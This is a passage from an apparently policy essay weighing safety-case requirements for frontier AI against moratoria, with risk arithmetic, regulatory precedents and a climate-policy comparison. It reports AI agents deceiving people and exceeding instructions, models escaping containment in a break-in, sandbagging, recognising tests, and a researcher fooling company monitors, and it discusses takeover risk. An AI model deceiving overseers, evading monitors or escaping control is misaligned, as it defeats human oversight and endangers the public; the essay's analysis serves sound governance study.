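The third version is harder to spot. The monitor still misses only 2% of attempts and the barrier stops 95% of all attempts in testing, but the same team wrote the software for both. A model clever enough to fool the monitor has probably also found the weakness in the barrier, so it gets past the barrier half the time. Corvane was wrong to multiply the two failure rates because the safeguards are not independent. The assessor could discover this only by testing them together or by asking how Corvane built them.

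There is also a sub-claim that Corvane did not write down, which is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If this is false, all three numbers could be wrong at once. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that it is true, and thinks the risk of escape would be 1 in 100 if it were false. The overall risk is then:

(0.95 × 0.00005) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00055, or about 1 in 1,800

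Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, and very little from the failures that Corvane described. To get under the limit without changing anything else, Corvane would have to raise the assessor's confidence in its tests to about 99.5%.

Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty when they examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks. It claimed that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The developer would have one day to notice the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the system down. They assigned these steps illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80%. Multiplying these levels together with their confidence in the reasoning that connected the steps gave an overall confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up all the doubts, gave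 zero. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the argument's seven parts.

Adding another safeguard to Corvane's case lowers the risk because the safeguards back one another up, whereas adding another step to the cyberattack case lowers the confidence because every step is necessary. A thorough case can therefore score worse than a careless one because its developer wrote down more of the things that have to be true. If an assessor looked only at the final figure, Corvane would have done better not to mention its assumption about testing. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues want assessors to check the logic of a case before calculating anything, and the creators of the method they used advise caution with the absolute figures.

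### Where to put the gates

A gate is a point that a developer may not pass without an accepted safety case. The law could put gates before training, internal use, release, or all three.

| Gate | Evidence available | What can go wrong before the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts, tests on smaller models, security plans | Accidents with earlier or smaller models |
| Before internal use | Tests on the trained model | Theft or escape during training |
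| Before release | Tests on the trained model, and experience from internal use | Theft, escape, or use of the model to build a more dangerous successor |

An earlier gate can prevent more harm, but it relies on weaker evidence, because before training Corvane can only predict what its model will be able to do. Belfield would introduce the pre-training gate gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need advance approval, which rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already require. Belfield doubts that the assessment would add much work, since frontier training runs are expensive and companies already plan them carefully.

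A release gate can draw on the best evidence, but it does not pause development. Corvane could train a model, use it to design a stronger one, and repeat this for years without applying to release anything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because companies use their most capable systems to speed up AI research. Their private decisions about those systems determine which products reach the public, and when. The Hugging Face break-in began in a closed test environment, where a release rule would not have applied.

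The gate before internal use is therefore especially important if the main worry is that AI will speed up its own development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent, even though companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. Existing law might cover some internal use. The paper examined more than 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could, in most cases, mean more than a public or commercial release.

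But internal use rarely has a clear starting date. Engineers may begin using a model while it is still in training, connect it to new tools and then train it further. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, rules written for separate product releases fail to govern systems that change continuously. A law could require a new safety case after certain changes, such as giving the model internet access or letting it write code for its successor.

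### How the main designs differ

*Affirmative safety* gives the regulator the most responsibility for deciding what counts as safe, because the regulator chooses the kinds of risk and sets the limits. The paper contrasts this with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, which is voluntary and sets no maximum risk.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* focuses more on how much freedom a developer should have to choose its methods. A safety case lets the developer, which usually knows more about its system than the regulator does, decide how to make it safe and then defend its choices. A regulator could instead write detailed rules, such as a list of compulsory tests. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, cheaper to comply with and more consistent across companies. But experts do not know which precise steps would make frontier AI safe, and rules can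 go out of date quickly. The paper concludes that safety cases suit frontier AI, partly because only a few well-funded companies would have to comply. As the frontier advances, regulators could turn the best practices they find in safety cases into rules for later systems with similar capabilities.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, specialists in safety engineering criticize much of this work, arguing that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. AI safety cases usually begin when a developer has a finished model and wants to release it. Aerospace engineers start the safety case when they start designing the aircraft, and maintain it until the aircraft goes out of service. The decisions they make along the way are what make the aircraft safe, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence that it is.

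If an AI model might help someone build a weapon, the developer would first ask whether it could remove the relevant information from the training data. If it could not remove all of that information, the developer would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add further safeguards for the requests that still got through. A named person or body would have to accept the remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns that a developer who writes the safety case only at the end may produce "paper safety", a document that justifies decisions the company has already made.

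This is a strong objection to a requirement with only a release gate. By release, the company has spent its money, and some of the best opportunities to make the model safer have passed. The critique also objects to dividing the work into separate cases, such as one for training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A regulator could still use several gates if the developer kept one continuous safety case and the assessor reviewed it at each gate.

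The AI Futures Project proposes assessing the whole company, while the other designs assess one system at a time. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from everything the company does, including training, internal use and release. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare the result with a risk ceiling, a legal maximum for a given period.

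The weights could easily decide the result. Suppose three assessors put Corvane's risk for next month at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, and the ceiling is 1%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.2%, so Corvane has to reduce its risk. If the most pessimistic assessor has a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, the average is 0.88%, so Corvane may continue as planned. Using the same weights for every company makes it harder for a government to favour one of them, but the government still has to choose the weights.

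The advantage of this design is that it can address whatever is dangerous. If Corvane caught its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, a compute limit would only slow the company down. A risk ceiling would give Corvane a reason to withdraw the model, improve its monitoring and put someone in charge of responding to such incidents, because each step would lower the assessors' risk estimates.

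The AI Futures Project also describes some weaknesses. A limit on near-term risk may not reward safety research that takes years to pay off. The estimates may also leave out harm that a company causes indirectly, for instance when a competitor steals its model. Assessors would also have to produce quantitative estimates that existing reviews lack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had employee-like access at Anthropic, but its published risk report contains no such estimates.

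### A ceiling of 1% a month

As an example, the AI Futures Project proposes an average ceiling of about 1% existential risk per company per month. It assumes that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period. The group supposes that a safety-case regime could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and then divides the risk among three frontier companies. It says it is highly uncertain about all of this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) treats the 75% as the upper end of a range.

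A 1% monthly risk sounds small, but it accumulates. Gan calculates that one company at this level for a year would create a risk of about 11%. If three companies each use their full allowance and their risks are independent, the chance of getting through a month without catastrophe is 0.99³, or about 97%. The cumulative risk after *n* months is:

1 − 0.99³ⁿ

This gives a risk of 30% after one year, 40% after about 17 months and 52% after two years. After 46 months the risk reaches 75%, the same as in the full-speed scenario.

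A monthly ceiling limits the total risk only if the dangerous period is short. The total in the example is 40% only if that period lasts about as long as it would at full speed, but the policy is meant to slow development. If the period lasted three years, each company would have to average just under 0.5% a month to keep the total at 40%. The ceiling would also have to fall if more companies reached the frontier. With six companies at 1% a month each, the total would reach 40% in less than nine months. A regulator could avoid both problems by capping the industry's total risk and dividing it among the companies, though they would then compete for shares.

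The AI Futures Project itself calls the ceiling "enormously high" in one sense, and compares it with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. A risk of 1% a month is about 1.4 in 100,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the harm would be the permanent loss of human control over the future, possibly including extinction. The ceiling is also more than a million times the yearly risk in the example from *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which concerned an event that kills 1,000 people.

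Aviation and nuclear regulators base their limits on how much risk the public should have to tolerate, and they can refuse permission to anyone who exceeds them. The AI Futures Project bases its much higher ceiling on how far the United States could reduce the risk by acting alone, assuming that other countries do not regulate adequately. It would lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China sped up. If its estimates are right, even a ceiling of 1% a month would prevent a large part of the danger. But the government would be legally allowing companies to take risks that no other industry may take, based on a forecast of what would happen otherwise.

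A much stricter ceiling might force every company to stop. The AI Futures Project thinks even 1% might be extremely difficult to achieve during very rapid progress. Companies would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to their data centres, and the assessors would have to believe that managers would follow those plans. With a ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year, a safety-case requirement would probably become a moratorium in practice.

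The regulator would also have to define the catastrophe. An AI takeover would probably happen in steps, and the AI Futures Project considers several dividing lines. One is the death of more than a billion people, which is clear but may come long after governments have lost the power to intervene. Another is when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off its data centre. The group prefers early warning points like this one, although they are vaguer and harder to agree on. Ideally, the group would like separate ceilings for several levels of harm, from catastrophe to extinction.

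## Whether a convincing safety case can be made today

To get its safety case accepted, the hypothetical company Corvane had to persuade an assessor that its monitor would miss only 2% of escape attempts. Critics of safety-case requirements doubt that any developer can support claims like this about a very capable model. If they are right, an honest assessor would have to refuse every application, and the requirement would become a de facto moratorium. If assessors accepted weak evidence instead, companies would have to file more paperwork but could otherwise carry on as before.

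A safety-case requirement is more likely to halt development if the standard is strict, especially once models are too capable for developers to argue that they are unable to cause a catastrophe. It is more likely to become a formality if the standard is vague, if developers choose their own tests, or if the assessor has no real power to refuse. An agency might also demand a case thousands of pages long, which would mainly favour companies with large compliance departments, or ask for proof of something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never uses a particular slur.

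A safety-case requirement works as its supporters intend only if some developers can pass and those that fail have to make their systems safer. Other industries have had such requirements for decades, with mixed results.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, fuel leaked from a pump that workers had restarted after maintenance, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first recommendation was for a law requiring operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

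The new regulations took effect in May 1993. Existing platforms could keep working while the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assessed their safety cases, but after 30 November 1995 it would be illegal to run one without an accepted case. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reported that all but one of 215 cases arrived by the submission deadline, and the last came a day late.

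By the end of March 1995, HSE had raised 13 problems that operators had to fix before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 more that might have led it to refuse, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Operators had resolved most of these problems by then, sometimes by fitting new equipment or protecting escape routes better against fire. Complying with the regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

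HSE also tried to estimate the effect on risk by comparing the expected number of deaths before and after the planned improvements at 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data. The total fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. These figures are predictions from the safety cases, not recorded deaths. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE thought it unlikely that the regulations alone were responsible, since companies had also changed their practices for other reasons after the disaster. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten named Cullen's report as the main influence.

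*What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, looked for an effect of the regulations on oil and gas leaks, which can cause major fires. Leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2011, or about 40% over the period, after allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth. However, the trend is not statistically significant once the model includes the oil price, which stands in for economic conditions. The study also has no data from before the regulations and no comparison group of installations they did not cover.

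The timing makes it even harder to credit the 1992 regulations with reducing leaks. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, leaks stayed within 10% of their 1995 level until 2005 and were about 40% below it from 2008 to 2010. The 2011 estimate is an outlier, at nearly five times the 1995 level. The government amended the regulations in 2005, but the model cannot separate the effect of that change from the effects of better technology or maintenance.

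The offshore record is good evidence that companies can meet a safety-case requirement and that assessors can find real faults, but much weaker evidence that the requirement prevented accidents. Offshore operators had advantages that AI developers lack. Engineers already understood how gas leaks and burns, and they could inspect the pipes and valves. HSE had thirty months to assess installations that changed fairly slowly, whereas an AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

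### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A recently completed safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that dated from design decisions made decades earlier.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech about the official inquiry he had led, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the military obtained the Nimrod's safety case. The aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to produce it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. It was handed over and signed off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks were still open, including the one that later destroyed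 the aircraft.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the inquiry's report, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The report, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An AI company could easily make the same assumption about a new model if its earlier models had caused no catastrophe.

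Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, auditors checked the process rather than the substance, and the conclusion tended to be whatever the customer or designer wanted. Cullen had already heard some of the same complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness told him that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate.

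Some AI safety researchers have a related worry. Greenblatt, whose view is discussed in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Haddon-Cave also found that people writing safety cases set out to show that equipment was safe when they should have been asking what could make it unsafe. He proposed calling the documents "risk cases" to change this attitude, but the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

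But Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and did not want to abolish them. He recommended shorter documents, written in-house with help from the people who operate and maintain the equipment. His findings therefore count against a requirement that rewards developers for producing documents, but not against one that makes them find and fix faults. The offshore operators had to answer hundreds of objections from a regulator that could shut them down.

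### How much AI tests can prove

AI developers rely heavily on tests, but what tests can prove is statistically limited. Suppose Corvane runs *n* independent tests and its model never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Corvane can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Corvane's limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model would escape within six months. To support that claim directly, the company would need about 30,000 simulated six-month periods without an escape. Dividing the claim into parts makes testing practical. If the monitor caught all of about 150 escape attempts, that would support the claim that it misses no more than 2%. About 60 successful tests of the network barrier would support the 5% figure. These figures still assume that the safeguards fail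 independently and that tests reflect ordinary use.

Google DeepMind has written a real safety case that depends largely on tests. It argues that a model is incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers do not want, because it lacks the necessary awareness of its situation and skill at stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the case might be inadequate. One argues that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The reviewers added that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision to deploy a model.

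The counter-case presents only one side, so it is not a full assessment of DeepMind's model. But its last point applies to every developer. An inability argument has to establish that a model could not do something dangerous under any conditions the safety case covers, while a test shows only what the model did on a particular task.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models now recognise when people are testing them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It also cites OpenAI's work on training models not to scheme, which reduced covert misbehaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test. The paper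 concludes that developers must narrow their safety claims once they have evidence that a model behaves differently when tested.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found mixed evidence on how much it matters if models suspect they are being tested. In hazardous tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of episodes that called for a single response and 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have made the model safer, since it might be more suspicious when a danger is obvious. In one episode, a model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then carried out the operator's instruction.

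Low percentages are not very reassuring either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research on this problem. When asked directly, frontier models can distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. What they learn about tests during training may also make them behave more safely under test, even if their reasoning shows no sign of it. In one set of experiments, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, but in another, such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

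Corvane needed the assessor to be about 99.5% confident that its model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. None of these findings would justify that much confidence. The alternative is to watch models closely while they work, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

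### What outside assessors have found

In 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR published the results as its first Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. The agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down.

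METR reviewed tests, information from the companies and records of past incidents, and found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions on hard tasks, to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agents that had taken drastic action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same.

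These results show that outsiders can learn a lot about a company's risks if they have enough access. They amount to a rough control argument. But the report gives no numerical estimates, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a company's risk was below a ceiling of 1% a month. The findings may also go out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the coming months, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two months after the report came out.

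The companies' own safety frameworks provide less material for a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the frameworks on each criterion would score 54%.

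| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best practice from any framework |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Copying one another could help companies most with governance. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Copying would help least with risk analysis, which a safety case depends on most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they already had.

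Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, a regulator relying on the frameworks as they stood often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Many frameworks say only that a company "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

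The companies may also be looking for risks too late. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned in October that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks were now emerging during development.

On this evidence, a developer could probably make a reasonable case that a current model under close monitoring could not sustain a large rogue deployment. It could not show that the chance of catastrophe was within the limits used in aviation or nuclear power. It also could not rely on tests to clear a model that was good at recognising and deceiving its testers. A strict numerical standard would therefore nearly halt frontier development today, while a standard as loose as the wording in most company frameworks would stop very little.

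### Narrower claims, rising standards and refusal

Supporters of safety cases reply that a developer does not have to prove that a model will be safe in every setting forever. Corvane's case covered six months of use by its own engineers. Anthropic has published a report only on sabotage by its models, and METR reviewed its argument. The report examines nine ways that sabotage could contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model could hide flaws in code to help future models, or copy itself out of the company. An assessor can test limited claims like these more easily than a general claim of safety.

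Limits on use help most against misuse, because a developer can control which customers can access a model and what it does for them. They help less against a model that ignores its limits, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face break-in. A set of narrow safety cases can also leave out an important danger. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had almost nothing on how to find risks the company had not already thought of.

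Evidence about AI goes out of date, so approval could expire after a set time unless a new review supported it. For risks from misaligned models, METR thinks reviewing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing each model at its public release. The assessor would have to work much faster than HSE did on offshore safety cases.

The standard could also rise as models become more capable. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a version of this for a government-run project to build AI that matches people in all cognitive areas. Technical teams would report on their models roughly every quarter, after each predetermined increase in computation, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The project would need a safety case to move to the next stage, and a board of technical experts could stop it from training a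 new model. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give the project time to react.

A regulator could start requiring safety cases now and raise the standard over time, because developers can still show that some models are incapable of causing a catastrophe. But the standard would become stricter just as good evidence became harder to get. Unless researchers find better ways to assess models, a rising standard would only delay the halt in development. The delay could still be useful, because developers would learn from the earlier cases and know what evidence they would need later.

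Supporters can also accept that a strict requirement might stop development, and argue that it should. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of a government project to be willing to give up on building such AI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest that finding out that people cannot understand a highly advanced system may itself be useful. A regulator has good reason to refuse permission when the possible harm is permanent and the developer cannot say how likely it is.

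This is a good answer to the complaint that a requirement might halt development, but it makes the choice of standard much more important, because a standard that no evidence could meet would amount to a permanent ban. Legislators could guard against this by requiring the assessor to publish examples of safety cases it would accept before the rule takes effect. If the assessor could not write one for the models the rule was meant to cover, legislators would know they were voting for a moratorium.

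## The comparison with climate regulation

Governments can cut greenhouse gas emissions by shrinking the economy, so that factories, power stations and cars run less, or by regulating the sources of the emissions and letting everything else carry on. Some people see a similar choice in AI policy. A blanket moratorium resembles shrinking the economy because it stops safe projects along with dangerous ones. A safety-case requirement resembles a rule that a power station must clean its exhaust before it may run, because a developer that meets the standard can continue.

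Few governments try to fight climate change by shrinking their economies, so the comparison seems to favour safety-case requirements over blanket moratoria. But regulators can measure carbon dioxide emissions, and engineers know how to generate power without them. The comparison is only useful if regulators can also measure the risks of AI and developers know how to build advanced systems safely.

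### Degrowth and the AI pause

Degrowth is the idea that rich countries should use less energy and material, even if their economies shrink. Members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, have debated online whether pausing AI is a similar idea. The person who started the debate complained that other members dismissed degrowth on the grounds that growth is good and can't be stopped, yet objected when people dismissed an AI pause in the same way.

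One commenter replied that two arguments of the same form can lead to different conclusions because the facts differ. Another gave examples of such differences, saying that degrowth would take away things people already have, while a pause would only ask them to forgo future progress. This commenter also thought that climate change was very unlikely to wipe out humanity, and that better technology and ordinary policies would probably bring about a shift to clean energy anyway. If climate change had more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within about twelve years, the commenter would have supported degrowth policies that seemed likely to help.

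The case against degrowth therefore depends partly on the existence of a cheaper remedy. Someone who thinks no such remedy exists for AI can accept the comparison and still want a moratorium. In a separate online debate, a critic of pausing AI pointed out that very few environmentalists want to halt all industry immediately. A supporter answered that preventing uncontrolled superintelligence requires halting the work that leads to it, whereas the world can prevent catastrophic warming without halting all industry.

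Opponents of AI regulation also link it to climate regulation. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes an essay in which Andreessen, a venture capitalist, listed both "existential risk" and "de-growth" as enemy ideas.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, connect the two subjects more literally. They work in post-growth economics, which includes degrowth and other approaches that reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that AI is more dangerous if companies develop it in an economy that pursues endless growth, because competition and profit reward speed over safety and because an AI might learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense. They would convert the main AI labs into not-for-profit bodies with collective ownership, and they favour specialised tools over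 AI agents that act on their own. They also support limits on data centres' energy use, or "compute budgets". Their table of policies does not include a moratorium.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but O'Neill and colleagues offer no direct evidence that developers in a post-growth economy would build safer models. Their resource caps also suit environmental harm better than catastrophic risk. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) recommends such caps because efficiency gains alone often increase the total use of a resource, while a cap limits it directly. An energy cap does not limit danger in the same way, because a company could train a dangerous model within its energy budget, and doing so would become easier each year as chips and algorithms improved.

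No moratorium in the current debate would come close to shrinking the whole economy. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have affected only the largest training runs of a few developers, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep using existing models. A closer equivalent in climate policy would be a ban on new coal-fired power stations, which stops one activity however clean a particular plant is. The comparison with degrowth would become more accurate if AI came to drive most economic growth. According to *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, stopping AI would then be like halting technology itself.

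### Two kinds of economy-wide rule

A cap on output and a carbon price can both cover an entire economy. The cap limits production whether or not it pollutes, while the carbon price charges firms for each tonne they emit, so they can keep producing if they cut their emissions or pay for them.

Suppose two firms must cut their emissions by 10 tonnes between them. Each unit of output earns a firm $20 and releases one tonne. The firms can also install cleaner equipment. Cutting *q* tonnes this way costs Firm A *q*²/2 dollars and Firm B 2*q*² dollars, so the same cut costs Firm B four times as much.

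| Rule | Firm A cuts | Firm B cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm reduces output by 5 units | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes | $200 |
| Each firm cuts emissions by 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes | $62.50 |
| Carbon price of $8 a tonne | 8 tonnes | 2 tonnes | $40 |

The limit on output costs the most because it gives the firms no credit for cleaner equipment. Equal emission cuts are much cheaper, at $12.50 for Firm A and $50 for Firm B. But once each firm has cut five tonnes, an extra tonne costs Firm A $5 and Firm B $20, so the firms could save money by shifting some of the cuts to Firm A. The total cost is lowest when an extra tonne costs both firms the same. For a firm that has cut *q* tonnes, the extra tonne costs *q* dollars if it is Firm A and 4*q* dollars if it is Firm B, so Firm A should cut 8 tonnes and Firm B 2, which makes the cost of an extra tonne $8 for both.

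A carbon price of $8 produces this split automatically. Each firm cuts emissions until cutting another tonne would cost more than the tax, so the regulator does not have to decide how much each firm should cut. The firms also pay tax on the tonnes they still emit, but the government can spend that money, so it is not a cost to the economy as a whole. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* described using a price in this way as a means of automatically screening out high-cost producers. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* gives the saving as one reason economists traditionally preferred such taxes to direct regulation when the state did not know firms' costs.

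The carbon price covers every firm and is still the cheapest rule, so wide coverage doesn't explain why the output limit is expensive. Nor does it explain the cost of a moratorium on AI, whose main weakness in this comparison is that it restricts development, including development that may be safe. A safety-case requirement restricts risk more directly, but it works more like the equal emission cuts than the carbon price, because every developer has to meet the same standard even if one could reduce its risk far more cheaply than another.

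In practice, climate policy has relied heavily on measures less elegant than carbon pricing. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes carbon pricing as difficult to enact and many existing schemes as full of loopholes. Much of the progress came from efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. Companies also often ignored improvements, such as better insulation, that would have saved them money, so governments had to supplement prices with mandates. A safety-case requirement could therefore be worth having even if a perfect price on AI risk would be cheaper.

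### What could serve as AI's carbon price

A tax on compute would be the easiest to administer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on data centres' electricity, on the carbon emissions from AI, and on the number of operations each company performs. These taxes are meant to make AI more efficient and would do little to distinguish safe computing from dangerous computing. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof points out that a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while an operation used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one used at a start-up.

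Corvane, the hypothetical company, would owe the same compute tax whether it used 10²⁷ operations to train a powerful new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Improving its monitoring would not lower the tax. It would even pay tax on the experiments it ran to test its safeguards.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggests a tax that is closer to the harm:

T = RM

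Here T is the tax on an AI system, R is the revenue it earns, and M is its misalignment, or how far it pushes the future away from what humanity wants. M runs from 0 for perfect alignment to 1 for complete misalignment. If Corvane's model earned $10 billion and had an M of 0.2, the company would pay $2 billion. If M were 1, it would pay the full $10 billion.

Corvane would then profit from making its model safer, but someone would have to measure M, and the evidence on models that recognise tests suggests that nobody can do this reliably. The tax would also miss a model that Corvane used only inside the company, since that model would earn no revenue.

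A government could instead try to tax the risk itself, by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the damage it would do. Three assessors in an earlier example put Corvane's risk for the next month at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. If the government valued the damage at $100 trillion, the tax for that month would be $200 billion on the first estimate, $500 billion on the second and $3 trillion on the third. Even the lowest bill would probably bankrupt Corvane, so the tax would work as a ban. Climate economists also disagree about the right price for a tonne of carbon, but they can agree on how many tonnes a power station emits. With AI, the amount of risk is also in dispute.

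Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others without paying for them, but think it is hard to quantify in advance. They warn that a company may treat a tax as a fee and carry on as before. When a harm is hard to reverse, they think a tax should fall close to the activity that creates it. For catastrophic risk, that would mean taxing development more than customers' use.

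They see other uses for AI taxes, even if no tax can price catastrophe accurately. The revenue could pay for the inspectors and technical experts that a safety-case requirement needs. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes. The US Congress can also pass tax laws with a simple majority, while many other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster.

Regulators could also cap the industry's total risk and let companies trade shares of it, as power companies trade emission permits in some countries. But Williams found, in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones if the things a regulator wants to control are not perfect substitutes. Tonnes of carbon dioxide from different chimneys are perfect substitutes, but a 0.1% chance of an AI-enabled pandemic is not equivalent to a 0.1% chance that people permanently lose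 control of AI. Trading would also let a company sell allowance it needed if assessors had underestimated its risk.

### Fixing a price or fixing a quantity

The carbon price in the two-firm example produced the intended cut because the regulator knew the firms' costs. Suppose the regulator sets the price at $8, but cutting emissions costs both firms twice as much as expected. Firm A then cuts 4 tonnes and Firm B cuts 1, so emissions fall by half the intended amount. If the regulator had instead fixed total emissions with tradable permits, the firms would still have cut 10 tonnes, but the cost would have doubled to $80.

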